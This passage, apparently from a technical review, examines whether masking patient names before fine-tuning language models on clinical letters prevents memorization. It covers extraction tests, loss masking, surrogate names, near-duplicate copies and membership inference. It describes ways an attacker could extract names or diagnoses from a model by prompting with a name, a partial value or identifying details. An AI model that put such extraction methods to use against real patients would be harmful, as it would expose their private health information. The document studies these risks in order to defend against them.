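| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 → 6 | 40 → 57 | 945 → 4,803 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12 → 19 | 38 → 24 | 1,234 → 499 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 → 8 | 83 → 48 | 1,781 → 5,469 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 51 → 40 | 90 → 70 | 1,183 → 1,437 |

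Szep and colleagues conclude that models memorize names that appear only in inputs, but the table supports this only weakly. The seven models produced a total of 90 correct names before fine-tuning and 84 after. When the models were given the first letter, the total rose from 96 to 216 for the four smallest models and fell from 211 to 142 for the three largest. Larger models produced more correct names, but they already did so before training on any of the summaries.

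Differences between training runs are also large. Szep and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B five times. When given the first letter, the model output the right name 91 times in one run and between 29 and 36 times in the other four, compared with 25 before fine-tuning. The number of times it output any name from the data ranged from 376 to 2,925. The number of different names rose from 719 to 1,334 in the run shown in the table, but ended below 719 in two of the other runs.

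The results on the other datasets were similar. On the financial documents, the same model output the right name 3,402 times before fine-tuning and 3,601 times after. These documents repeat stock names like John Doe, which a model can guess. On the pathology reports, the model never output the right name before or after fine-tuning.

Szep and colleagues found that a prompt describing a "data recovery task" made the fine-tuned model output 46,186 names from the discharge summaries, far more than the plain prompt did. The untuned model output 45,637 names with the data recovery prompt, so fine-tuning can explain very little of the total, although Szep and colleagues take the higher count as a sign that the plain prompt underestimates memorization.

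The best evidence for an effect is that the fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B gave the names in the summaries clearly higher probabilities than the untuned model did. Some of this increase is probably memorization, but some may come from learning which kinds of names German discharge letters contain and where they occur. A comparison with names in held-back summaries would separate the two.

The weak link between a name's frequency and its extraction also needs careful interpretation. The R² of 0.237 corresponds to a moderate correlation of about 0.49. The researchers calculated it from counts of any name with the first letter given, so it partly reflects which names the model tends to guess.

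### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Szep and colleagues report that models memorize names they never have to write. This is surprising because Schwarzschild and colleagues found almost no memorization of codes that the model had to write but could copy from its input, and not having to write a name should reduce memorization further.

One possible reason is that the two studies may have calculated the loss differently. Schwarzschild and colleagues left the input out of the loss. Szep and colleagues used Hugging Face's SFTTrainer, a common training tool that can calculate the loss on the whole text or only on the target, and they don't report which they chose. If they used the whole text, the model was trained to predict every name in the summaries, even though those names appeared only in the input and not in the follow-up plan. Repeating the experiment with each setting would test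 this explanation.

The tests also differ. Random codes are almost impossible to guess, so a high rank is good evidence of memorization, but the untuned model could already have guessed many of the names that Szep and colleagues counted. Allowing for that, the two sets of results are fairly close, and neither shows much memorization of strings that the model did not have to recall during training.

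### Training the model to prefer masked text

Szep and colleagues also tried to remove names from the output after fine-tuning, using direct preference optimization. This method trains on pairs of continuations and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. They built 5,636 pairs from 150-token stretches of the discharge summaries whose next 20 tokens contained at least two pieces of personal information. The rejected continuation was the original 20 tokens, and the preferred one was the same tokens with the personal information masked.

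The method worked best on Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model tested. The number of names from the data in the model's output fell from 5,469 to 18, and the number of correct names it gave when given the first letter fell from 48 to 3. The score for the follow-up plans fell from 0.739 to 0.701. On Llama 3.2 1B, averaged over five runs, the number of correct names when given the first letter fell only from 45.6 to 31.0, and the number of different names among them hardly changed.

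After fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model output far fewer names than the 1,781 it had output before any fine-tuning, so it had learned to avoid names in general. This is useful against ordinary prompts, but it doesn't show that the model had lost what it memorized, because the test prompts closely resembled the preference pairs and an attacker who blocks the placeholder might still get names.

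The follow-up plans contained placeholders, and ordinary fine-tuning had already raised the number of placeholders in the model's output from 1,788 to 4,507. Masking the targets thus changed what the model wrote even when the prompt came from an unmasked input.

### Leaving names out of the loss

Leaving the whole input out of the loss is common in fine-tuning on pairs. The same idea works for single words. In loss masking, the name stays in the text, but the model does not train to predict it. Each token gets a weight $m_i$, which is 0 for the tokens of a name and 1 for all others:

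$$L = -\sum_{i} m_i \log p(t_i \mid t_{<i}).$$

If names are masked only in the loss, the model still reads the surname in "we saw Ms Ostrivander again" before it predicts "again". The loss weight has to be 0 for every token of the name. If the detector misses "ander", the model is trained to predict "ander" after "Ostriv".

With loss masking, the model doesn't learn to write placeholders, and it can still use the names to tell the people in a letter apart. Where a name belongs, it will tend to write what it would have written before fine-tuning. *Controlled Generation for Private Synthetic Text* (2025) describes a version that adds a term to the loss to push the model away from the untuned model's predictions on private tokens.

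Loss masking may also lead to less memorization than placeholders when the detector misses a mention. Suppose a letter names Ostrivander three times and the detector misses the third. If the program replaces the first two with placeholders, the model has to recall the name to predict the third. With loss masking, the first two stay in the text, so the model can copy the name from them. If the results for codes carry over to names, it will memorize much less. This doesn't help when the detector misses the first mention.

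*Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization* (Kosireddy and Lucas, 2025) tested loss masking on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Kosireddy and Lucas put the same invented email signature, with a name, address, phone number and email address, into 100 emails from the Enron collection and trained for three epochs. They then prompted the model with a sign-off and the invented name, and generated 100 samples. All 100 contained the complete signature when the model was trained without loss masking, and none did when it was trained with it. With an empty prompt, the figures were 47 and 0.

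The effect is clear, but the test was easy because the researchers knew exactly where the signature was, so there was no risk of a detector missing it. They tested only one signature and counted only complete copies, which would have excluded an output with just the phone number. They also didn't measure exposure, which could have revealed weaker memorization.

#### Names as cues

A second experiment by Kosireddy and Lucas points to a serious limit of loss masking, although they designed it to test a hidden trigger that lets a company recognize its own model. They inserted the trigger, a meaningless three-word phrase, into 100 emails and added a fixed notice at the end of each. When they masked the phrase in the loss, the model never wrote it in 100 samples from an empty prompt, compared with 6 percent of samples without loss masking. But when the prompt contained the phrase, the model wrote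 the notice 89 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent without loss masking.

If the phrase were a patient's name, "Ostrivander", and the notice were her diagnosis, the model would leak the diagnosis to anyone who typed her name, even though it would never write her name unprompted. The notice was identical in 100 emails, and few facts about a patient are repeated that often. Still, the models that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained partly memorized links between an identifier and a diagnosis from one example each. Leaving a name out of the loss, or leaving it only in the input, prevents the model from learning to write the name, but the model can still use it as a cue unless it is removed from the text.

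#### Compared with a pseudonymized baseline

Loss masking would be worth this risk if the names helped the model learn the rest of the text. Boutet, Magnana and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Anonymization by Design of Language Modeling* by fine-tuning BERT, which fills gaps in text, and GPT-2 on English discharge summaries and French hospital records. Their method keeps identifying words as context but never trains the model to predict them. The pseudonymized baseline replaces every direct identifier, such as a name or phone number, with an "X", which the model is trained to predict like any other word.

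On BERT, both approaches protected the direct identifiers about equally well, and keeping the identifiers as context made the model slightly better at predicting other words. On GPT-2, the two approaches gave almost the same privacy and accuracy. All versions of BERT also did about equally well at classifying patients by smoking status. The names were therefore of little use to the model, which is an argument for a clinic with a GPT-style model to simply replace them.

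The accuracy figures are hard to interpret, however. After 64 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-2 predicted nearly every token correctly. Boutet and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was repeating its training text, but they also use token accuracy to measure usefulness, so a method that reduces memorization looks less useful than it is.

*Leverage Unlearning to Sanitize LLMs* (2025) describes a variant that replaces each identifier with a padding token and leaves that token out of the loss. If the padding token also replaces the name in the context for later words, the model doesn't receive the name as input and isn't trained to produce a placeholder. For a clinic that doesn't need the names, this would combine the main advantages of replacement and loss masking.

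#### Choosing the tokens without a name list

Boutet and colleagues also excluded from the loss every word that occurs in only one patient's records. Such words made up 60 percent of the distinct words in their data but less than 3 percent of the running text. This rule would catch the misspelling "Ostrivandr", which a name detector may miss, if no other patient's file contains it. It would miss a doctor's name that appears in many patients' files. When the researchers protected only direct identifiers, GPT-2 gradually memorized many of the other words unique to one patient, with either loss masking or the "X".

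Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Surprise Masking*, use a different rule. A public model that has not trained on the private data scores short runs of tokens, and the program leaves the most surprising ones out of the loss:

$$\frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_n}{n} \ge \tau.$$

Here $\ell_1$ to $\ell_n$ are the public model's losses on the $n$ tokens of a run, and $\tau$ is the threshold. If "Ostrivander" takes four tokens and has a total loss of 19.4 nats, its average is about 4.9 nats per token. "Smith" also has a loss of about 4.9 nats, but on a single token, so a run containing it and three easily predicted words averages only about 1.2. A threshold between these two averages would leave "Ostrivander" out of the loss and keep "Smith" in. That suits this purpose quite well, because detectors tend to miss rare names.

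Tyagi and colleagues tested invented values, such as usernames, account numbers and recovery credentials, rather than personal names. They placed 100 such values in the answers of 10,000 coding conversations, so each value appeared in 100 conversations, and fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on them. They then gave an attacker roughly the first three quarters of each value and let the model try 128 times to complete it. Approximate recovery fell from 66.3 percent to 2.3 percent at the strictest setting, and the model still learned the coding task. When they instead left the same number of random tokens out of the loss, recovery was between 66 and 80 percent.

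The same rule is much worse at finding personal information to delete. On a benchmark with 82 kinds of personal information, its F1 was 0.28, compared with 0.785 for a tagger trained for the task. It marks too many ordinary words, and deleting them would damage the text. Leaving them out of the loss does less harm, because the model still receives them as input and can learn the same words from other examples. A clinic could therefore replace the names its detector finds and use the surprise rule on the remaining text, where it may catch some of the names the detector missed.

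## Whether the text around the masked names is still reproduced

Names make up only a small part of a clinic letter. If each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, two of the 40 tokens in the passage about Ms Ostrivander's rash and Dr Vellacott's ointment are surnames. The model trains on the other 38 whether or not the clinic masks the surnames. Two mechanisms with opposing effects influence whether it later reproduces those 38 tokens.

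A name can cue the model to reproduce the text that follows it. The model predicts each token from all the tokens before it, and a rare surname narrows down the matching letters in the training data far better than "we saw" does. If training has linked "Ostrivander" to the words that follow it, removing the surname could remove the cue the model needs to reproduce the passage.

However, if memorization depends mostly on how many times the model is trained on the letter, the model will memorize the other 38 tokens about as well as it would without masking.

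### Names as a way into a passage

Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023), in *Speak, Memory*, showed how closely a model can tie names to passages. They asked GPT-4 to fill in a character's hidden name in passages of 40 to 60 tokens from 571 works of fiction. The passages contained no other named entities. GPT-4 was right for 98 percent of the passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76 percent of those from the first *Harry Potter* book. One of the researchers tried the same task without looking anything up and got none right. Always answering "Mary", the most frequent name, would have scored 0.6 percent. GPT-4 did far worse on most books, averaging 2 percent on English-language novels from outside the United States and Britain. It scored higher on books whose text appears more often on the web.

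This test goes from the passage to the name, while the cue argument depends on going from the name to the passage. The result counts slightly against that argument, because GPT-4 could identify Alice from the remaining words when the prompt contained no name. But the web holds a great many copies of *Alice*, and a clinic letter gets far less exposure.

Jiang and Ferraro (2024), in *Memorization Over Reasoning?*, changed the names in excerpts from television scripts, films and novels and asked GPT-4o which work each excerpt came from. With the original names it was right 96 percent of the time, even when it had only 25 words to go on. With other names in their place, it needed much more text:

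| Length of excerpt | Original names | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| 25 words | 96% | 26% |
| 50 words | 96% | 48% |
| 100 words | 96% | 52% |
| Full excerpt, about 300 words | 96% | 74% |

Placeholders such as "P0" reduced identification less than false names did, and GPT-4o still identified 82 percent of the full excerpts with placeholders. Replacing other distinctive words, such as unusual terms, made no difference. Names were the main cue, but the task was to identify a work, not to reproduce its text. A viewer can recognize *The Big Bang Theory* from the names "Sheldon" and "Leonard" without remembering any of its lines.

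Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) did look at reproduction, in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*. They collected 442 paragraphs that GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model, could continue exactly for 50 tokens when given the first 50. They then replaced each prompt token in turn with a random one. In one paragraph, changing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt, cut the exact continuation from 50 tokens to 5. They also found a component in one of the model's lower layers that mainly attends to rare words, such as "Washington". A rare surname could well help trigger a memorized continuation. On average, though, changing a token disrupted memorized paragraphs less than unmemorized ones.

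Chang and colleagues, Jiang and Ferraro, and Stoehr and colleagues all altered the prompt for a model that had trained on the real names, rather than masking names in the training data. Such a model may depend on a name and do badly without it. A model trained on "Ms [NAME]" never saw the surname, so it can link the passage only to the remaining details (the rash, the hand and the month). When someone prompts it with the masked text, no cue is missing. These experiments therefore probably overstate how much masking before training would reduce copying. They are a better guide to what happens when someone prompts with the unmasked letter.

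Masking names before training can still make letters harder to tell apart. Suppose 200 of the clinic's letters begin "Thank you for referring Ms [NAME], who has had a rash". Even a model that has memorized all 200 must divide its probability among 200 continuations, which adds about 7.6 bits to its loss on each one where the letters diverge. Greedy decoding from this opening reproduces at most one of the letters. Repeated sampling can reproduce many of them, however, and a prompt that continues "on the left hand since March" may single out one letter again.

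If each patient's letter has its own surrogate name, that name can prompt the model to reproduce the letter's text just as the real one did. An outsider doesn't know which surrogate belongs to which patient, but can try a list of a thousand surnames one by one.

Some training experiments, such as those in *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), support the cue argument indirectly. The paper reports on models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, trained on books in a form that separated passages from the text at the start of the context. Verbatim recall stayed low even for the most repeated passages, although the models' perplexity kept falling. A passage can thus become more predictable to a model without the model reproducing it from an ordinary prompt. The salutation of a letter also stands near the start, but a placeholder changes only a word or two of that opening.

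In the other experiment, Borkar and colleagues made most of a set of email addresses unextractable by removing training text that shared a name with them. Names evidently connect one text to another, but the researchers deleted the whole overlapping text, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the name from that of the words around it.

### Ten copies with ten surrogates

Suppose the clinic's data contains the same letter ten times, as drafts and as copies to other doctors, and the masking program draws a new surrogate name for each copy, so that no two are identical. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much such near-copies add to memorization.

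They generated passages of 100 tokens and planted each one ten times in a collection of books, once in its exact form and nine times with some tokens replaced. They trained existing models on the books for one epoch. A membership inference attack then tried to distinguish the planted passages from similar ones that they had left out. Finally, they worked out how many exact copies would have made the attack equally successful:

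$$\text{equivalent exact copies} = 1 + 9\rho.$$

Here $\rho$ is the value of one altered copy as a fraction of the value of an exact copy. The table gives the results for GPT-Neo 1.3B, with the number of equivalent copies calculated from $\rho$.

| Tokens replaced, out of 100 | $\rho$ | Equivalent exact copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.898 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 0.781 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 0.646 | 6.8 |
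| 20 | 0.452 | 5.1 |
| 50 | 0.186 | 2.7 |

Other models gave similar figures. With ten tokens replaced, $\rho$ ranged from 0.60 on Gemma-2B to 0.65 on GPT-Neo.

If the data contains ten copies of a 100-token letter, names might account for 5 of the tokens in each copy. When the program draws a new surrogate for each copy, the model memorizes any one version of this letter about as strongly as it would from eight identical copies. Using the same placeholder or pseudonym in every copy keeps all ten identical, so it doesn't provide even this small reduction.

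Even that may be optimistic for the surrounding text, because the attack scores every token of the passage, including the replaced ones, while a test of the surrounding text would leave the names out. Tokenizers also usually split a rare surname into several adjacent tokens, so masking names leaves longer unbroken runs of text than scattered replacements do. Shilov and colleagues found slightly more memorization when the replacements were unevenly spread. It made little difference whether they replaced the same positions in every copy, as masking does, or different ones.

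The data no longer contains the version with "Ostrivander" in it. If the same figures hold without an exact copy, which the experiment didn't test, ten altered copies would still have about the same effect as 7.8 exact ones. The model could have learned nearly everything in these letters except her surname.

The number of tokens changed matters more than the meaning of the substitute. With ten tokens replaced, $\rho$ was 0.65 when the new words suited the context and 0.54 when they were random. A realistic surname suits the context, so it probably disrupts memorization a little less than a random word would. When language models paraphrased the copies in full, $\rho$ fell much further, to between 0.13 and 0.34, and was lowest for the paraphrases that shared the fewest words with the original.

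A successful membership inference attack doesn't mean that the model will output the passage, so Shilov and colleagues also prompted the models with the first 50 tokens and compared the output with the true continuation. On GPT-Neo 2.7B, the average BLEU score was 0.059 after a single copy and 0.308 after ten exact copies. When nine of the ten copies had 5 of their 100 tokens replaced, the score was 0.237, and with 10 replaced it was 0.170. The near-copies therefore produced about 70 percent and 45 percent of the increase that exact copies did. These shares are rough because the scores varied widely between passages.

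### Completing text whose exact wording is absent

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They then collected 50-token sequences that each model completed exactly from the first 25 tokens, deleted every exact occurrence of these sequences from the training data, and trained new models from scratch.

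The new models still completed about 40 percent of the deleted sequences. The researchers checked a random sample of these and found near-copies of every one in the original data. When they instead deleted any stretch of text that shared at least five consecutive tokens with a sequence, the figure fell to about 1 percent, and more of the sequences the models still completed were predictable patterns such as Roman numerals.

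In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on damaged copies of texts too recent to have been in the models' earlier training data. Each text was about 1,000 characters long, and the researchers made 2,000 copies of it, replacing some tokens with random ones. Even when each token had a 50% chance of being replaced, the smallest model they tested, with 0.5 billion parameters, learned to complete the text word for word.

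The damage fell in different places in each copy, so every token survived in about half of them and the model could reconstruct the whole text. With name masking, if the detector finds every mention, "Ostrivander" survives in no copy and the model has nothing to restore it from. But the words around the patient's name survive in every copy, which should make them easier to learn than the damaged text was. A clinic is unlikely to have 2,000 copies of a letter, though, so the experiment shows what is possible rather than how often it happens.

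A result from pretraining suggests the opposite. The developers of Apertus, an open language model, used Goldfish loss, which leaves selected tokens throughout the training text out of the loss. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the models trained on some books up to 128 times, yet their output matched those books no better than it matched books they had never trained on. The developers attribute this to broken links between the opening of a passage and the rest of it.

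Leaving only names out of the loss is a much weaker version of this. It leaves gaps at the names, where the model may guess wrongly and drift away from the passage, but the model still trains on all the text between them. Replacing names with a placeholder leaves no gaps, because the model learns to write [NAME] and continue. Liu and colleagues also present their experiment with damaged copies as a counterexample to Goldfish loss. If several near-copies have gaps in different places, the model can learn from one copy what another leaves out.

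#### Templates and deduplication

Most clinics have few letters that appear in ten copies but many written from the same template. Shilov and colleagues found the same thing on Wikipedia, where articles about French communes are almost identical except for the commune's name and a few details.

In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned models for one epoch on a million 128-token sequences from each of six datasets, then tested whether the models could produce tokens 51 to 100 of a sequence from the first 50. Pythia 1.4B memorized 4.59 percent of the sequences from the Enron emails but 0.015 percent of those from general web text. For emails and chats, the number of duplicates and how compressible the text was were good predictors of which sequences a model would memorize. The researchers take this as a sign that duplicated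 and templated text causes much of the memorization in such data.

If two letters from one template differ only in the patient's name, replacing the name with a placeholder makes them identical. By the measurements above, this slightly strengthens memorization of the template. This is often harmless, since a standard paragraph about how to apply an ointment reveals nothing about anyone. It is more harmful if the repeated text is one patient's history, which doctors have pasted from letter to letter.

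The clinic can use this effect by removing duplicates while the placeholders are in place, because the copies are then identical and easy to find, and inserting surrogates afterwards. If it inserts the surrogates first, a program that looks for exact repeats of 50 tokens will miss two copies of a letter if different surrogates interrupt every run of that length.

Changed names can hide copying in the output as well. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) warns that a model can alter memorized text slightly, so that it looks new but keeps the memorized content. A filter that blocks only exact matches would let the letter through with "Keller" in it, so a tester has to normalize the names before comparing the texts.

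### Models trained on de-identified records

Hospitals often remove names and other identifiers from records before researchers use them, so models trained on such records give some idea of what remains after masking. In *Generation and evaluation of artificial mental health records for Natural Language Processing*, Ive, Viani and colleagues (2020) trained a text generator on discharge summaries from 24,273 patients of a London mental health trust. Placeholders had already replaced patients' and relatives' names, phone numbers and similar details. The generator received key phrases from a real paragraph and facts such as the diagnosis and the patient's age, then wrote a new version of that paragraph.

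To measure memorization, the researchers had the model regenerate sentences from its training data. Some sentences contained a rare run of words (in the lowest quarter by frequency), and others contained a common one (in the highest quarter). The researchers used 1,000 sentences of each kind for each length of run. They counted how often the run was already in the key phrases and how often it appeared in the output.

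| Length of run | Rare, in key phrases | Rare, in output | Common, in key phrases | Common, in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 40% | 48% | 16% | 48% |
| 3 words | 12% | 34% | 4% | 43% |
| 5 words | 0.8% | 29% | 0.3% | 41% |

Ive and colleagues subtract the first figure from the second for two-word runs. They conclude that the generator had memorized 8 percent of the rare runs and 32 percent of the common ones, and that the risk of revealing identifiable information is low.

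The results for rare five-word runs are less reassuring. The key phrases contained fewer than 1 percent of these runs, but the generator wrote 29 percent of them. Not all of this is memorization, since the key phrases often contained part of a run and the rest may have been easy to guess. The study doesn't include the same test on sentences from records outside the training data, which would show how much guessing explains. It also doesn't compare the generator with one trained on records with the original names. So the figures show that a generator trained on masked records can reproduce unusual wording from them, but not whether masking made this less common.

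In *De-identification is not enough*, Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to assign diagnosis codes, using 8,066 de-identified discharge summaries from the MIMIC-III hospital records. They then tested membership inference, in which an attacker who has a patient's note tries to tell from the classifier's output whether the note was in the training data. The attack had an AUC of 0.79, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It correctly flagged training notes 47 percentage points more often than it wrongly flagged others. Cutting the maximum note length from 4,000 tokens to 1,500 reduced this gap to 39 points but made the classifier less accurate.

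The attacker must already have the note and learns only that the clinic used it for training. This can still be sensitive if every patient in the training data has the same stigmatized condition. However, the attack provides little evidence about copying, because a classifier doesn't generate text.

Sarkar and colleagues did not train a classifier on notes with the names left in, but they discuss an earlier study in which Vakili and Dalianis ran a membership inference attack on language models trained on sentences with either real names or pseudonyms. The attack worked about equally well on both. Vakili and Dalianis concluded that membership inference cannot detect the benefit of pseudonyms, whereas Sarkar and colleagues conclude that pseudonyms don't protect against membership inference.

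Both conclusions fit the result, since the attack scores a whole sentence and the name is only a small part of it. The result is fairly strong evidence that changing names alone leaves much of the memorization of the surrounding text in place. Every sentence in that experiment contained a name, so names made up a larger share of the text than they do in most letters. Lukas and colleagues found that membership inference weakened after masking, but they masked much more than names.

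### How the remaining text can identify someone

Zhao and colleagues describe de-identification as removing predefined categories such as names, addresses and identification numbers, so it can miss an unusual medicine like the ones they planted. Ive and colleagues give the example of a record with a sentence about wide press coverage of the patient's accident. The sentence contains no identifier, but a reader can search for the accident and find the patient's name in a newspaper.

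Ordinary details can identify a person in combination, even when the person's name is masked. Suppose a letter describes a woman in her fifties who tunes pianos for a living in a town of 20,000. If half the town's residents are women, one in seven is in their fifties and one in a thousand is a piano tuner, only one or two people in the town would fit the description. This calculation treats the details as independent, which is only roughly true.

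Such details can also serve as a cue in place of the name. A neighbour who knows that the piano tuner goes to the clinic can prompt the model with her age and occupation and see whether it continues with her diagnosis. Masking removes the surname but leaves the next most surprising words in the letter, and memorizing those also substantially lowers the training loss.

Whether the text around a masked name identifies someone depends on who reads it. A stranger who sees "The rash on the left hand had spread by March" can't tell who the patient is, but an employer who remembers her bandaged hand and her absence that month may recognize her. Masking more categories of information can't fully prevent this, because no list of categories can account for everything a reader already knows.

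### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have masked personal names before fine-tuning a language model and then counted both the copied names and the copied passages in its freely generated text. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) comes closest. It uses the same baseline as Boutet and colleagues, which replaces every direct identifier with an "X". The paper counts a patient as exposed if the model outputs any of the patient's identifiers, in the right place or elsewhere. This is a sensible test for names, but for the rest of the record the paper relies on membership inference, which doesn't measure how much text the model would copy.

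A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could fine-tune the same model on four versions of the same letters: with the original names, with placeholders, with surrogates, and with the original names kept but an equal number of ordinary words replaced. They could then let each model write freely, normalize the names, and count the long runs of text its output shares with the training letters and with held-out letters. If names are special cues, masking them should reduce copying more than replacing ordinary words does. If only the number of changed tokens matters, surrogates and replaced words should give similar results, and placeholders should reduce copying least.

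Even a reassuring result would apply only to the new letters. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce passages it memorized in earlier training, and masking the new data cannot remove those.

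## What masking costs in fidelity and diversity

A model trained on letters with masked names may write worse letters. It may put a tag where the patient's name belongs, confuse two people or give everyone the same name. Separating three properties of generated text helps to measure this damage. Fidelity is how closely the text resembles real text in content, style and usefulness. Diversity is how much the generated texts differ from one another, and novelty is how much they differ from the training text.

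McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) point out in *How much do language models copy from their training data?* that a model's output can be diverse without being novel if it copies many different training sentences. The reverse happens when the model keeps repeating the same new sentence.

### One measure of each

Suppose the training letters contain "The rash has spread", "Her knee is better" and "She sleeps well now", and three models write three sentences each. Distinct-2, a common measure of diversity, is the number of different pairs of adjacent words in the output divided by the total number of pairs. Novelty is the number of pairs in the output that do not occur in the training text.

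| Output | Different pairs | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The three training sentences | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| "His cough has gone", three times | 3 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| "The rash is better", "Her cough has gone", "She sleeps badly now" | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

Surrogates can raise both scores artificially. "We saw Ms Keller again" and "We saw Ms Osei again" differ in two of their four word pairs, though only the name has changed. Normalizing the names before counting removes this effect.

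More novelty isn't always better, since random words would score very highly for novelty. McCoy and colleagues found that the sampling settings that raised novelty also lowered quality. They also compared the models with human text from the same source. In Wikipedia articles, 6 percent of the word pairs people wrote were new, compared with 2 to 3 percent of those models wrote.

Testers often measure fidelity by comparing the output with a reference text. ROUGE-1 counts the words that the two share. If the reference is "The rash has spread" and the model writes "The rash has cleared", three of the four words match and the score is 0.75, even though the meaning is the opposite. Letters that a model writes freely have no single reference, so testers can use MAUVE, which compares a set of generated texts with a set of real ones and gives a score from 0 to 1. A language model turns each text into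 a list of numbers, and the score is high if the lists from the two sets have similar distributions.

### Why perplexity misleads here

Many studies of masking measure quality by perplexity, but perplexities on masked and unmasked text are not comparable. For example, a passage might have 16 ordinary tokens, each with a loss of 2 nats, and the surname Ostrivander, which has four tokens and a total loss of 19.4 nats. The average loss is 51.4/20, or 2.57 nats, for a perplexity of about 13. In the masked version, a single placeholder with almost no loss replaces the surname, so the average falls to 32/17, or 1.88 nats, for a perplexity of about 6.6. Perplexity falls by about half, although the model predicts the ordinary words as well as before.

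Xiao, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *PrivacyMind*, give the general reason. If $P$ is the true distribution of texts, $Q$ is the model's distribution and $M$ is the masking, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M(P)\,\|\,M(Q)) \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q).$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. Masking makes texts that differ only in names identical, so this measure no longer includes the model's mistakes about names.

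Testing on unmasked text has the opposite problem. A model that gives [NAME] a probability of 99 percent after "Ms" has only 1 percent left for all real surnames. This adds about 4.6 nats to the loss on each surname and raises the model's perplexity, even if it writes everything else perfectly. A fairer test gives each model the passage in the form it was trained on and averages the loss over only the words that masking does not change.

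### What goes wrong in the text

#### Tags in the output

Placeholders and keyed hashes cause this problem, which Furukawa and Oprea saw in many of their model's medical answers.

*Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification* (Landes, Chaise and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of RoBERTa, a model that fills gaps in text. One was trained on MIMIC-III, a collection of about two million hospital notes in which tags made of brackets and asterisks replace names, dates and other identifiers. The other was trained on a copy with surrogates, or realistic values, in place of the tags. After "Delivering OB: Dr.", the model trained on tags filled the gap with an asterisk, while the other wrote "Jones". A tester who searches only for complete tags would miss that asterisk, so the search should also include stray brackets and other fragments.

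Scores on another task may not reveal the problem. Landes and colleagues fine-tuned both versions to find identifiers in medical records. For names, the larger RoBERTa model had an F1 of 99.3 percent after training on tags and 99.1 percent after training on surrogates. A multilingual model had 99.1 percent with tags and 99.3 percent with surrogates.

#### People who share a tag

If every name is replaced with [NAME], a letter about two sisters no longer shows which one stopped the ointment. Deleting the names has the same effect, and using a new surrogate at each mention makes one patient look like several. Xiao and colleagues unintentionally give an extreme example, a masked sentence in which [NAME] replaces both the patient's name and his disease, hemophilia, so he visits a medical center "for [NAME] treatment". They also warn that deleting names can remove the subject or object of a sentence.

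To test whether the model confuses people, the clinic can give it notes about two patients with different conditions and check that the letter gives each one the right diagnosis. Numbered placeholders and consistent pseudonyms mostly avoid this confusion if the detector finds every mention. If it misses one, the patient appears under two names.

#### Lost or contradictory cues

A name often indicates a person's gender and something about their language or culture. Placeholders remove these cues, while randomly chosen surrogates can contradict the surrounding text. If a letter says that Ms Nowak's grandson translated for her from Polish, renaming her Ms O'Brien makes the letter odd. When a tag in the hospital notes did not indicate a gender, Landes and colleagues chose one at random, so a man's name could appear in a sentence about a woman. They also replaced dates with random ones between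 2010 and 2022, which could put a patient's discharge years before her admission.

Yermilov, Raheja and Chernodub (2023), in *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving NLP with Anonymized Data*, replaced people, places and organizations in news articles with similar ones, matching people by gender and language of origin. To test whether the replacements contradicted the surrounding text, they trained a classifier to tell the original articles from the altered ones. It had an F1 of 97 to 99 percent. Realistic names evidently still introduce contradictions, as in their example of a United States president called John Smith.

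When GPT-3 and ChatGPT chose what to replace and with what, the classifier's F1 fell to 75 percent. Yermilov and colleagues attribute this to substitutes that fit the context better. Part of the reason may be that this method replaced fewer names. On a separate benchmark, it left 34 percent of people's names unchanged, compared with 2.5 percent for the tagger Flair. But the tagger spaCy left 23 percent unchanged, and articles altered with it were still easy to recognize, so better substitutes probably helped too. *Semantically-Aware LLM Agent to Enhance Privacy in Conversational AI Services* (2025) applies the same test to chatbot prompts and reports that changes were hardest to detect when only selected entities were replaced.

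#### A narrow or flat range of names

If the pool of surrogate names is small, the masked text contains too few different names. A longer list adds variety, but if the program draws every name equally often, rare names appear as often as common ones, whereas real letters contain many Smiths and few Ostrivanders. Landes and colleagues avoided this by drawing names in proportion to their frequency in the population.

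The chance that two randomly chosen characters share a name is a good measure of this. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, calculate it as

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)},$$

where $N$ is the number of characters and $c_i$ is the number of them with name $i$. If four of ten characters are called Elara, two are called Elias and the other four have different names, the result is (12 + 2)/90, or about 16 percent. A clinic can compare this figure for its model's output with the figure for the original letters, counting each person once per letter.

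#### Ordinary words masked by mistake

Every scheme also damages the text when the detector marks something that isn't a name. *TIDE 2.0* (2026) describes a physician review in which most such mistakes changed the clinical meaning of the note. These errors reduce fidelity without protecting anyone. Reading a sample of the masked passages is the simplest way to find them.

### How much performance masking costs

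#### Summaries and court cases

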